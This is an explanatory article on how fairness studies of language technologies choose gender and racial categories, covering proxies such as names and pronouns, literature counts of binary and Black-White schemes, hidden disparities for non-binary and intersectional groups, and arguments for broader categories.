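# Binary Gender and a Few Racial Categories in Fairness Research on Language Technologies

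## How fairness studies sort people into groups

Language technologies are computer systems that process human language, such as machine translation, search engines, résumé screeners, chatbots and the large language models behind them. Fairness research on these systems examines whether they treat some groups of people worse than others. For example, a translation system may refer to every doctor as "he", or a hiring tool may give the same résumé a lower score under a different name. To detect such differences, researchers must first choose which groups to compare. Most published studies compare women with men, or a few of the racial groups used in US statistics. These studies produce no results for anyone outside the groups they compare.

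A typical study involves four decisions. The researcher first chooses an attribute, such as gender or race, and then a category scheme, which is the list of groups into which the study sorts people. Because the system under test usually receives only text, the researcher also chooses a proxy, an observable sign such as a first name or a pronoun that stands in for a person's own statement of identity. Finally, the researcher chooses a score to compare across the groups. A difference in that score is a disparity.

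Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) made all four decisions in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, which tested whether five current language models judge applicants differently by race and gender. Their scheme combined four racial groups (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian) with two genders (male, female), making eight combinations. The proxy was the applicant's name, with five names for each combination. They put each of the 40 names on 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 emergency-room cases, so that versions of the same case differed only in the name. For scores, they asked the models for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four candidates. Across 40,726 requests, none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any demographic effect they measured, or more.

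The design comes from labour economics. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts that field's finding that otherwise identical résumés drew more call-backs under White-sounding names than under Black-sounding ones. Vohra and Ravikiran's version is careful, but its eight combinations include no Native American or non-binary applicants (non-binary describes people whose gender is not, or not only, woman or man), so the reassuring result doesn't extend to them.

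The score a study uses can matter as much as the groups it compares. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) cites a 2024 audit by Nghiem and colleagues in which two models favoured female names when choosing among job candidates but assigned candidates with female names lower salaries than equally qualified candidates with male names.

### A template test, step by step

Many studies use a template test, which puts different identity words, names or pronouns into the same sentence and compares the responses. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced a template test that later researchers copied widely. It tests coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing.

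Rudinger and colleagues wrote a pair of sentences for each of 60 occupations. In one sentence, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", and a reader can easily tell that "she" is the paramedic. In the companion sentence, "she" was already dead, so "she" must be the passenger. They added versions with "someone" in place of the second person, here the passenger, and wrote every sentence with *he*, *she* and *they*, which gave 720 sentences. When they checked the intended answers with online workers, a majority agreed on 718.

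Then they ran three coreference systems of the time. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which each system linked the pronoun to the occupation. Since the occupation is the correct answer in half the sentences, an error-free system would score 50 in every cell.

| System | he | she | they |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based | 72 | 29 | 1 |
| Statistical | 71 | 63 | 50 |
| Neural | 87 | 80 | 36 |

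The test became known for showing that the rule-based system readily identified a man as the paramedic but often failed to do so for a woman.

Rudinger and colleagues used three gender categories when they chose pronouns, but only two when they turned the counts into a measure of bias. For each occupation, they subtracted the percentage for *he* from the percentage for *she* and compared the difference with the share of women in that occupation according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The subtraction leaves out *they*, and the employment figures have no matching category. The main analysis therefore omits the most extreme number in the table, the 1 in the top row. Rudinger and colleagues acknowledged that their two or three gender values reflected the limits of the data sets they had.

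The test can't separate prejudice against non-binary people from difficulty with the grammar of *they*, so that 1 doesn't directly measure prejudice. *They* is also the ordinary plural pronoun, and English speakers have long used it for a single person of unknown gender. The systems often linked it to neither person in the sentence, and Rudinger and colleagues suspected that the plural use was the reason.

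Even with three pronouns, the test omits anyone who uses a neopronoun (a newer third-person pronoun such as *xe* or *ze*), and it counts a non-binary person who goes by *she* with women. It also can't distinguish trans people, whose gender differs from the sex recorded at their birth. A trans woman and any other woman share a pronoun, so a system could treat them quite differently without the results showing it. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods* (Zhao and colleagues, 2018) presents a similar test with only male and female pronouns. Rudinger and colleagues warned that their sentences can demonstrate bias in a system but can't prove its absence, so a good score doesn't establish that a system is fair even to women and men.

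### What "gender" refers to

The paramedic test varies a pronoun, and its readers draw conclusions about people from the results. That inference is less reliable than it looks, because the word "gender" can mean several things.

*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) uses *sex* only for physical characteristics such as chromosomes and genitalia. A midwife who writes "female" on a birth record is recording sex. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a woman, a man, both or neither, so someone recorded as female at birth may be a man. Grammatical gender is a way of sorting nouns so that other words agree with them. The French word for table, for example, is feminine even though a table is not female. Lexical gender is part of what a word means, as in "mother" or "waitress".

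*Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) adds two more senses of gender. Referential gender arises when a speaker refers to a particular person with a gendered word, typically a pronoun. It can change with the setting, as when some men who perform in drag are called *she* on stage and *he* off it. Social gender consists of other people's expectations. For example, many readers of "My cousin is a librarian" will picture a woman, although the sentence contains no feminine word.

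These senses often coincide, so they are easy to confuse. In *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) reviewed 176 papers on gender bias in natural language processing (NLP), the research field behind language technologies. They found that the papers consistently conflated linguistic and social gender. They also saw in most of the papers what they call the "folk" model, in which gender is determined by the body, is binary and never changes.

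One way to avoid this problem is to make narrower claims. *WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) revised the paramedic test, added *xe*, and limited its conclusions to how systems handle pronouns. It had to adapt 17% of the original templates because *they* takes a different verb form ("he was", "they were").

### Three senses of race

Racial classification depends a good deal on who does it. Self-identified race is what a person says they are, observed race is what other people take them to be, and reflected race is what the person believes others take them to be. A woman might write "Latina" on a form, be taken for White by a new colleague, and assume that the colleague sees her as Arab. Because race is a product of history rather than biology, none of the three is the "true" value.

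Different measures of race suit different questions. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) recommend observed race for studying discrimination, since a landlord or an employer acts on what they perceive. They recommend the race a person selects on a form for studying rates of illness, and reflected race for studying people's sense of having suffered discrimination. A study that uses the wrong measure can understate a disparity.

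Researchers don't always know how the race labels in their data were assigned. The best-known dispute in algorithmic fairness concerns COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported that it gave Black and White defendants high risk scores at different rates. Their data came from a Florida sheriff's office, which had recorded a race for each defendant. When Hanna and colleagues asked one of the journalists how the office had assigned those labels, he did not know.

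Racial categories usually come from the US government. *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), lists seven minimum groups: White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, American Indian or Alaska Native, Middle Eastern or North African, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. OMB puts them all in one question and encourages people to select as many as apply. Vohra and Ravikiran's scheme covers four of the seven and assigns each name to exactly one. The Trump administration has proposed dropping race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

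### What each proxy can show

| Proxy | Example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pronouns | *he*, *she* and *they* in one sentence | Whether a system handles the same sentence differently when the pronoun changes | Anyone's gender identity |
| First names | "Emily" or "Lakisha" on one résumé | How a system responds to the group a name suggests | How the bearer identifies; whether race or social class caused the response |
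| Word pairs | "father" and "mother" | Whether a model associates one word of the pair more closely with, say, careers | Anything about people for whom the language has no matching word |
| Identity keywords | "I am a Black woman" | How a system responds to an open statement, including one about a rare identity | How it treats people who never state their group |
| Self-report | A survey answer attached to a person's own writing | How well a system serves people who say they belong to a group | How strangers perceive those people |

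Self-report is the only one of these methods that involves asking people, and researchers seldom use it. For gender, 52 of the 176 papers that Devinney and colleagues read used pronouns, 35 used word pairs, 29 used first names, and one used the authors' own statements of their gender. For race, *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Waseem and colleagues, 2021) found three common sources in 79 papers, none of which captures self-identified race: lists of names, keywords in sentences such as "I am a ...", and a set of tweets with labels inferred from census groups.

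Many audits rely on first names. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, reviewed the evidence on guessing identity from names. One comparison used self-reports from nearly 20,000 people who had published social science articles, most of them in the US. Overall error ranged from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the software. The software mislabeled people who identify as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African 55 to 75% of the time, compared with less than 10% for those who identify as White, Chinese or Korean. For non-binary people the error rate is almost always 100%, because the software has no non-binary category.

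Those figures seriously undermine a study that uses names to count real people, such as the women who publish in a journal. They matter less for an audit with invented applicants, where the name only has to suggest a group to the model, much as it would to a recruiter. In such an audit, the name stands in for observed race. Vohra and Ravikiran concede, however, that names also hint at social class, and that a weak effect might only mean that the models did not link the names to the groups.

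A larger difficulty is that different proxies for the same group give different results. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled a user's race or gender (Black or White, male or female) through a first name, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and also used dialect to signal race. They measured how far each cue shifted the answer from the one given without a cue, then compared the shifts across cues. The shifts produced by different lists of names for the same racial group correlated at 0.99, but those produced by African American English correlated with those from the other cues for Black users at only 0.49. When the type of cue stayed the same, the shifts for Black and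 White users correlated at 0.98.

Part of that 0.98 may come from adding any extra line about the user, regardless of what it says. But in GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the disparity depended on the cue. With some cues, Black users got more favourable answers, and with others, less favourable ones. A researcher who finds a gap between names needs a second kind of cue to support a claim about the group.

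### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

A disparity's effect on people depends on the kind of harm involved, and the literature commonly distinguishes two kinds. Stańczak and Augenstein explain that an allocational harm is an unjust distribution of opportunities or resources, such as when an applicant loses a job or a loan. A representational harm lies in how a system portrays a group. Examples include stereotypes, writing "politician" for a man but "female politician" for a woman, and erasure, which means leaving a group out of data, outputs or measurements.

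A single software error can both deny someone an opportunity and misrepresent who they are. Cao and Daumé imagine software that extracts work histories from résumés and assumes that a person's pronouns never change. If a candidate has transitioned, the program may fail to link him to his earlier jobs, so he may lose credit for them and perhaps miss out on the post. Cao and Daumé also describe translation software that misgenders someone by choosing a pronoun for a gender that is not theirs.

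Comparing groups is a good way to detect harms such as a refused loan if the study's categories include the applicant's group, but it is poor at detecting erasure. For example, if a chatbot gets pronouns right 95% of the time for both women and men but gets them wrong for every user of *xe*, a study with two genders will find no disparity.

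## Which categories published studies use

Several literature reviews have counted the category schemes in published papers. About nine in ten papers on gender bias consider only women and men. Categories vary more in research on race, where the most common scheme, with only Black and White groups, makes up less than half of the schemes counted.

### Gender

Devinney and colleagues made the most detailed count of gender categories. In the summer of 2020 they took 126 papers on gender bias from the bibliographies of two earlier publications. In September 2021 they searched three databases for papers from 2020 and 2021, found 85 that fit their criteria, and drew 50 of them at random. They read every paper and tagged it by how it treated gender. A paper could get more than one tag.

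| Tag | 2020 sample (126 papers) | 2021 sample (50 papers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary: considers only women and men | 118 | 41 |
| Non-binary-inclusive: works with more than two genders | 1 | 4 |
| Trans-inclusive: looks beyond women and men who are not trans | 1 | 7 |
| Neutral: has a category for mixed groups or unknown gender | 7 | 6 |

Of the eight papers in the 2020 sample that lack the binary tag, only Cao and Daumé's contained enough explanation for Devinney and colleagues to work out what "gender" meant.

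The share of papers that treated gender as binary fell from 94% to 82% between the two samples. Researchers' habits may well have changed, but this is weak evidence of it, because the samples came from different places and each paper in the 2021 sample accounts for two percentage points. Nine papers in that sample recognised more than two genders, but more than half of them had trouble applying the idea, for instance because few non-binary people took part or appeared in the data. Some did manage it, including Hansson and colleagues, who wrote a Swedish version of the paramedic test that includes *hen*, a gender-neutral pronoun.

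A third gender category in a study isn't necessarily for non-binary people. The 13 papers with the "neutral" tag used theirs for mixed groups or people of unknown gender. In their earlier work on news articles, Devinney and colleagues set up a category for people who were neither women nor men, but it mostly contained references to groups of both. They had to collect different texts before they could study non-binary people.

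A longer list of genders can also remain binary, so the number of categories doesn't show whether a study is inclusive. *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 by asking it to suggest occupations for people described as a man, a woman, a trans man or a trans woman. The study can detect worse treatment of trans women than of other women, which a pronoun test can't, but it has no result for non-binary people because everyone on its list is a woman or a man.

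*Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) provides the newest count. In January 2025, Ghosh and Wilson collected 189 papers on bias in AI systems published since 2014. The papers came from two large AI conferences (NeurIPS and AAAI), from FAccT, the main conference on fairness in computing, and from the ACL Anthology, an online archive of papers from nearly all NLP conferences. Of the 151 papers that dealt with gender, 138 (91%) used only binary gender, which is close to the figure for Devinney and colleagues' 2020 sample.

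The agreement is reassuring, but Ghosh and Wilson's sample pools ten years of papers, so the 91% can't be used to tell whether the most recent ones did better. The sample is also far from complete. From the ACL Anthology, they kept only papers whose title or abstract mentioned AI or large language models along with bias, harm or stereotypes, and they got 208 matches for all kinds of bias. By mid-2021, Stańczak and Augenstein had already identified 224 papers in the same archive on gender bias alone. Many of the missing papers probably never used the term "AI". Some of the 189 papers are also about systems that generate or retrieve images, so the count isn't limited to language research.

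Stańczak and Augenstein reviewed 304 papers from before June 2021. They searched the ACL Anthology, NeurIPS and FAccT, then added relevant work that those papers cited. They too concluded that the field mostly distinguishes only male and female. Shared data sets and formulas may be part of the reason. According to Stańczak and Augenstein, many of the data sets contain few examples involving non-binary people. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reports that researchers designed most formulas for measuring bias with two genders in mind, and that papers usually don't mention when a formula could handle more. A new study that uses an existing data set and formula will therefore cover only two genders unless the researchers make an effort to include others.

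### Race

Far fewer papers deal with race. In December 2020, Field and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, which they put at about 6,200 papers, for "race", "racial" or "racism". They found 165 papers and kept the 79 that engaged with race. Of the rest, 37 used "racism" only as a type of abusive language and 30 mentioned race only in passing, for example as a topic for future work. They found no paper on race in machine translation or coreference resolution, although an earlier review had found 28 papers on bias in those two areas.

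Some of the 79 papers never name any racial groups. In the rest, Field and colleagues counted 47 category schemes, with each scheme counted separately if a paper had several:

- 20 had only Black and White.
- 13 had four or more groups, often with "other", "mixed" or a box for free text.
- 8 had some other selection from Black, White, Asian and Hispanic, such as Black and Hispanic.
- 4 had exactly those four groups.
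- 2 had White and non-White.

Of the 47 schemes, 20 (43%) used Black and White, which is less than the majority Field and colleagues describe. Another 17 (36%) had at least four groups, so research on race was less uniform than research on gender, even in 2020. But very few papers considered Native Americans or Pacific Islanders, even among those that took their definitions from the US census.

The number of groups depended heavily on the proxy. The table sorts the 47 schemes by how the researchers identified race.

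| How researchers identified race | Schemes | Only Black and White | Four or more groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First or last names | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Labels aligned with census groups | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Identity keywords | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-report | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Software prediction | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Crowd workers or public sources | 6 | 1 | 2 |

None of the 11 schemes based on names had four groups, while five of the six based on self-report did. These numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense. People filling in a form can tick any box the researcher provides, and researchers can easily add another word to the list in a template test. Adding a group is harder with names, because researchers first have to establish which names suggest it.

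Researchers often avoid that work by borrowing a list of names. In 1998, Greenwald and colleagues published a list covering only two racial groups, made up of names that introductory psychology students had judged more likely to belong to either White or Black Americans. In 2017, Caliskan and colleagues used some of those names in a test of word associations, dropping some of the Black names because they were too rare in the data. Six of the papers in Field and colleagues' sample took their names from that test. None of the six mentioned the dropped names, and they contained little discussion of whether students' judgements from 1998 suited the new task.

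Ready-made test sentences have the same effect. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad released in 2018 to test software that rates the sentiment of a text. Its racial material is half African-American and half European, and its gender terms are binary. The equal split is useful for a controlled comparison, but researchers can't use the corpus to test how software treats a third group.

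Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, read 60 full-length papers from the first three years of FAccT, 2018 to 2020, that discussed fairness or discrimination and mentioned race. Many of these papers aren't about language. Of the 60 papers, 24 used race only as an example or a concept and didn't divide people into groups. Another 12 presented a method for "group A" and "group B" and let the user decide who those groups were. The remaining 24 named specific groups.

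Those 24 papers used 14 different schemes. Eleven papers compared Black and White people, three compared White with non-White people, two compared Black with non-Black people, and two used skin tone. Eight papers used more than two racial groups, with nine different lists among them. All nine lists included Black and White people, seven included Hispanic people, and five included Asian people.

Such variety makes results hard to compare, sometimes even within one paper. Abdu and colleagues describe a paper that reported results for seven categories, then for five, then for two. Asian and Hispanic people had their own categories in the list of seven but not in the list of five. Both lists included "Other", and the paper didn't make clear whether the five-category analysis counted Asian and Hispanic people as "Other" or left them out.

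Field and colleagues found that papers cited the census more often than any other source for their racial categories. Abdu and colleagues studied a different set of papers and found that none used the exact list from the census. These findings are compatible because a researcher can take the definitions of "Black" and "White" from the census and ignore the other groups.

### People of more than one race

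Every racial scheme also needs a rule for people who belong to more than one of its groups. Abdu and colleagues found that only 3 of the 24 papers that named groups stated their rule. One paper put all multiracial people in a "mixed" category, one put them under "other", and one excluded them.

How a study assigns people to racial categories can change its result. Suppose a model approves loans for 60 of 100 White applicants, 40 of 100 Black applicants, and 14 of 20 applicants who are both Black and White. A researcher who leaves out the last 20 will report a gap of 20 percentage points. Counting them in both groups reduces the gap to about 17 points, and counting them only as Black reduces it to 15. All three rules are defensible, but readers who don't know which rule each study used can't tell how much of the difference between two studies comes from the rule. Abdu and colleagues also worry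 that a company could deliberately pick whichever scheme makes its system look fair.

A separate category for multiracial people at least shows how a study classified them. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) sorted the identities of real or imaginary patrons into six groups, including "Two or More Races". But such a group combines people who may have little in common, such as someone who is Black and White and someone who is Asian and Native American. A system could treat the two very differently without changing the group's average.

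### Racial categories since 2020

Both counts of racial categories end in 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, and searches turned up no newer one. Ghosh and Wilson found 57 papers on race or ethnicity in their sample, which runs to January 2025, but they didn't sort those papers by the groups they compared.

Recent studies have used different numbers of racial categories, from two in Tonneau and colleagues' study to six in the library study, which included American Indian or Alaska Native. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), a study of how language models represent race internally, covered only White, Asian and Black patients in its clinical analysis because the only suitable data set had too few people from other groups. These examples are too few to show what is typical, so it remains unknown whether the share of Black-and-White studies has risen or fallen since large language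 models became the main object of research.

### Other attributes and combinations

Research on bias covers gender more than any other category. Among the 189 papers that Ghosh and Wilson collected, 80% dealt with gender, 30% with race or ethnicity, 21% with age, 19% with religion and 13% with nationality. These shares overlap because many papers covered several attributes. Fifty-eight papers covered only gender. Only a few looked at caste, stuttering or lesser-known dialects.

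Papers on sexuality often use long lists of categories, while papers on gender rarely use more than two. Hobbs (2025), in *Theories of "Sexuality" in Natural Language Processing Bias Research*, applied Devinney and colleagues' method to 55 papers collected in February and March 2025. Twenty-seven of them considered more than three sexual identities, and only six were limited to gay and straight. The proxy probably explains part of the difference from gender, since 40 of the 55 papers used a set list of identity words, the same kind of proxy that tended to go with longer lists in research on race.

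A paper can list many identity terms and still misuse them. Hobbs found one paper that gave "non-binary" as an example of a sexual orientation and another that listed "transgender" under sexual orientation in a table. Papers can also list more terms than they report separate results for. Only 25 of the 55 papers went beyond simply comparing heterosexual and LGBTQ+ people.

Even a study with many categories can miss intersectional groups, which are defined by two or more attributes at once. For example, a study that compares women with men and, separately, Black people with White people produces no result for Black women. Field and colleagues found that almost all the papers on race examined one attribute at a time. The few exceptions concerned statistical associations between words. Ghosh and Wilson later counted 34 papers out of 189 that studied gender together with race or ethnicity. This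 suggests that studying attributes together has become more common, though the two reviews drew on different venues and may not have applied the same standard.

Papers about people whom binary schemes exclude often have this gap too. In *Queer NLP*, Weber, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 papers in the ACL Anthology about language technology and LGBTQIA+ people, and found that most disregard intersectionality. They began with a keyword search, added papers they knew of or found through other search engines, and included papers from the 2025 ACL conference. Judging whether a paper disregards intersectionality isn't straightforward, however. One person read each paper, and when a second person checked a random 11, their agreement on intersectionality was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

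Twenty-five of the papers in the review investigate gender-neutral pronouns or neopronouns. This is a small literature compared with the 224 papers on gender bias that the same archive held by 2021.

The language studied also limits the categories, since a study of English pronouns can't show how a system handles Swedish *hen*. In Devinney and colleagues' 2020 sample, 82.5% of papers dealt only with English. In their 2021 sample, 42% dealt with other languages, though the change in sampling makes this trend uncertain too. Weber and colleagues found 35 languages in their sample of 86 papers, but 66 papers covered English, and 20 languages appeared in only one paper each. In machine translation, all but one language pair included English.

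Some of that imbalance comes from what the ACL Anthology covers. Weber and colleagues point to workshops in Spain, Italy and Brazil that publish research on LGBTQIA+ people and language technology outside the archive. A Spanish series on detecting supportive messages, which began with messages about LGBTQIA+ people, drew 8 papers in 2023 and 16 in 2024. Researchers working in English have barely studied the topic.

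## The case for more categories

Researchers who want more categories mostly accept that comparing groups is a good way to find unfair treatment. Their complaint is that the usual comparisons omit people whom the systems also affect. The argument has five premises:

1. People outside the usual categories use language technologies, or other people use the technologies on them.
2. The systems can harm them in ways that they don't harm the groups a study lists.
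3. A test that omits a group can't detect harm to that group.
4. Researchers or companies then call the system fair because it passed the test.
5. Harm to a small or unlisted group matters as much as the same harm to a large one.

The conclusion is that fairness tests should cover more groups. Zhou makes this case for queer people in *Queer Bias in Natural Language Processing*, and Ghosh and Wilson want more research on communities outside the West for similar reasons.

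It is an empirical question whether these people use the systems, whether the systems harm them, and whether anyone then calls the systems fair, although calling something a harm also involves a moral judgement. What a test can detect follows from how the test works. The last premise is moral, and without it the others describe a gap in the research but give no reason to fill it.

### Use and harm

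People outside the usual categories use these systems. For *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people in August and September 2026 about asking chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Sixty were LGBTQ+, 21 were trans and 15 were non-binary. Some LGBTQ+ participants felt a chatbot might be less biased against them than the people they knew offline. On average, LGBTQ+ participants were about 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot in a given situation, though the comparison group had only 13 people. But people who avoid chatbots can still be affected by language technology, because an employer can run an applicant's résumé through software without asking.

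The claim that the harms are distinct needs more support. Misgendering is one example of how they differ. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) points out that misgendering a trans man denies that he belongs to a gender everyone recognises, while misgendering a non-binary person erases the gender itself and forces the person into one of two others. A test with only two genders has no correct answer for a non-binary person.

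A system can also get the pronoun right and still treat people differently. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write 40 stories each about a man, a woman and a non-binary person doing things like buying a car or applying for jobs. ChatGPT consistently used *they* for the non-binary characters, but their problems often came from their gender, most frequently from being misgendered. The men mostly worried about unemployment and the women about money. In one story, a car's "ability to accommodate diverse needs" reflects the non-binary buyer's fluid identity.

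Gaba and colleagues also interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT's responses. The nine non-binary or trans participants described condescending and stereotyped portrayals, while women objected more to emotional and traditional portrayals, and men had fewer concerns. Nine people are too few to show how common the complaint is, but interviews with only women and men would probably have missed it.

### The survey by Dev and colleagues

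Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) give a much-cited account of these harms in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*. They surveyed 19 non-binary people who were familiar with AI, most of them researchers, software engineers or students. Twelve lived in the US. Seventeen of the 19 were White, and none were Black, Indigenous or Latinx, which Dev and colleagues acknowledge severely limits their conclusions.

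Respondents tried demonstrations of three tasks: named entity recognition (finding the names of people, organisations and so on in a text), coreference resolution and machine translation. Dev and colleagues then asked whether each task could have bad outcomes for non-binary people, without suggesting any. For each task, at least 16 of the 19 respondents could think of some. They rated the severity from 1 (no impact on lives) to 5 (significantly hinders lives). The table shows how many of those who gave a rating chose 4 or 5.

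| Task | A representational harm they named | Rated 4 or 5 | An allocational harm they named | Rated 4 or 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named entity recognition | The software doesn't recognise "A Boyd" as a person | 4 of 17 | A résumé scanner rejects an applicant for "not having a name" | 6 of 16 |
| Coreference resolution | The software links *they* to a football team instead of to the player, Alice Smith | 9 of 17 | A ranking by citations misses mentions of someone as *xe* | 7 of 14 |
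| Machine translation | Swedish *hen* becomes "her" or "him" | 11 of 17 | Mistranslated evidence costs someone a visa | 8 of 15 |

Respondents worried about misgendering in all three tasks. They also worried about insurance software that rejects a claim because the diagnosis doesn't seem to match the patient's gender, grading tools that mark neopronouns as errors, and systems that reveal a trans person's former name by linking records from different places.

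Some of these answers came from experience, but many are informed predictions because the questions were about what could happen. The answers support the premise that the systems can harm non-binary people in distinct ways, but provide no estimate of how often this happens.

### What Dev and colleagues found in older models

Dev and colleagues then looked for causes in the word representations of the time. One method, GloVe, turns each word into a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so words with similar uses get similar numbers. They trained GloVe on English Wikipedia, which contained *he* more than 15 million times, *she* 4.8 million times and *xe* about 4,500 times. Most of those 4,500 were the name of an organisation called Xe, and *ze* was mostly a Polish word. In the resulting representations, the closest words to *she* included "her" and "woman", while the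 closest to *xe* were fragments such as "xa" and "gtx".

A standard test for gender stereotypes could easily have missed the problem. It measures how similar the numbers representing gendered words are to those representing occupations, with values near 0 meaning that the words are unrelated. For "nurse", "woman" scored 0.75 and "man" 0.62, which fits a familiar stereotype. "Nonbinary" scored 0.13 for "nurse" and 0.04 for "doctor" because the word was too rare in GloVe's training data for the model to learn much about it. A researcher might mistake these low scores for a lack of bias.

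Dev and colleagues found that the words closest to "transman" included negative ones such as "dishonest" and "careless", while those closest to "man" included "good" and "great". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because "transman" is a rare word and representations of rare words are unreliable. They also grouped "transman" and "transwoman" with the non-binary words, although many trans people are men or women.

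They also tested BERT, an early language model that predicts missing words. They gave it sentences in which someone with a unisex name went to the hospital for "his", "her", "their", "xir" or "zir" appointment, and had it fill in the pronoun at the start of the next sentence. BERT picked the matching pronoun 86% of the time for *he*, 79% for *she*, 52% for *they*, and, predictably, never for *xe* or *ze*, since neither was in its vocabulary. A study of only women and men would have reported a gap of about 8 percentage points and missed the 34-point gap between *he* and *they*.

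GloVe and BERT are outdated, so their scores can't be used to judge current chatbots. But the scores show that the omission in bias research had consequences in 2021, when the largest failures affected pronouns that most studies didn't test.

### How equal scores can hide a harm

A fairness test that uses only two gender categories can miss a large disparity. A hypothetical system has 1,000 users: 495 men, 495 women and 10 non-binary people. It makes errors for 10% of the men, 10% of the women and 60% of the non-binary users. A study that compares women with men will measure a gender gap of zero. The overall error rate, 10.5%, doesn't reveal the problem either. If the researchers count five of the non-binary users as women and five as men, both groups' error rates rise to 10.5% and the gap is still zero.

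Combining groups can hide a disparity even when the study includes everyone. Suppose a racial category contains 800 people from one group, with an error rate of 5%, and 200 from another, with a rate of 25%. The system makes 40 errors in the first group and 50 in the second, so the category's overall error rate is 9%. If the comparison group also has an error rate of 9%, the study will find no disparity, although the system fails a quarter of the smaller group.

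These numbers are invented, but similar masking occurs in practice. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a system that approves only Black men and White women. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, it approves half of each race and half of each gender, so it looks fair by either attribute, yet it rejects every Black woman. When Kearns and colleagues applied standard machine learning methods to real data sets, they found similar violations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that even methods designed to make systems fairer often equalise results for single attributes while leaving substantial disparities between intersectional groups. This research concerns automated decisions in general, so it doesn't show how common masking is in language technologies.

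*Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) warns that people might see a system with such hidden disparities as fair. It is harder to establish how often this happens. Rudinger and colleagues warned against that reading, and a study that limits its conclusions to women and men makes no false claim about anyone else. But the harm to other people still goes undetected, so the argument for more categories doesn't depend entirely on exaggerated claims.

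### Giving small groups the same protection

Adding a category achieves little if the fairness measure gives it almost no weight. The measure that Kearns and colleagues propose multiplies the difference between a group's result and the overall result by the group's share of the population, and checks whether the product is below a set tolerance. In the example with 10 non-binary users, the difference is 49.5 percentage points and the group's share is 1%, so the product is about 0.5 points. With a tolerance of 1 point, the system passes, and it would pass even if it failed all ten of those users.

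Kearns and colleagues used this weighting because results for small groups are statistically uncertain. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) object to it on moral grounds in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. They propose a principle of "minimal justice", under which the standard of fairness must not be lower for some groups, such as those that have historically faced discrimination. This is a modest demand, since it requires only equal weight. People who accept it can still disagree about how much evidence researchers need before declaring a system unfair.

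### Crenshaw's argument about combined discrimination

Longer lists of races and genders don't help intersectional groups if a study still examines each attribute separately. The best-known argument against separate analysis comes from US law. Crenshaw's *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) examined how courts handled Black women's discrimination suits.

In one case, five Black women sued General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a layoff based on seniority. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women, all of them White, before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company. It refused to consider race and sex together, saying the law did not create a special class of Black women.

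Another court made nearly the opposite mistake. It wouldn't let a Black woman represent all the women at a helicopter manufacturer, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She could then use only statistics about Black women, and the sample was too small to prove her case.

Crenshaw explains that discrimination against Black women sometimes resembles what White women experience, sometimes resembles what Black men experience, and sometimes combines the two. It can also be specific to Black women. She compares this to an accident at an intersection, where the cars that cause it may come from any direction or several at once. She calls the resulting experience "greater than the sum of racism and sexism".

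*Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) recounts Buolamwini and Gebru's test of three commercial face recognition systems. Error rates were at most 7.1% for White women and 12% for Black men, which add up to 19.1%. For Black women, they ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%. Adding the rates for the other two groups would have underestimated the rate for Black women, so researchers had to test Black women as a group.

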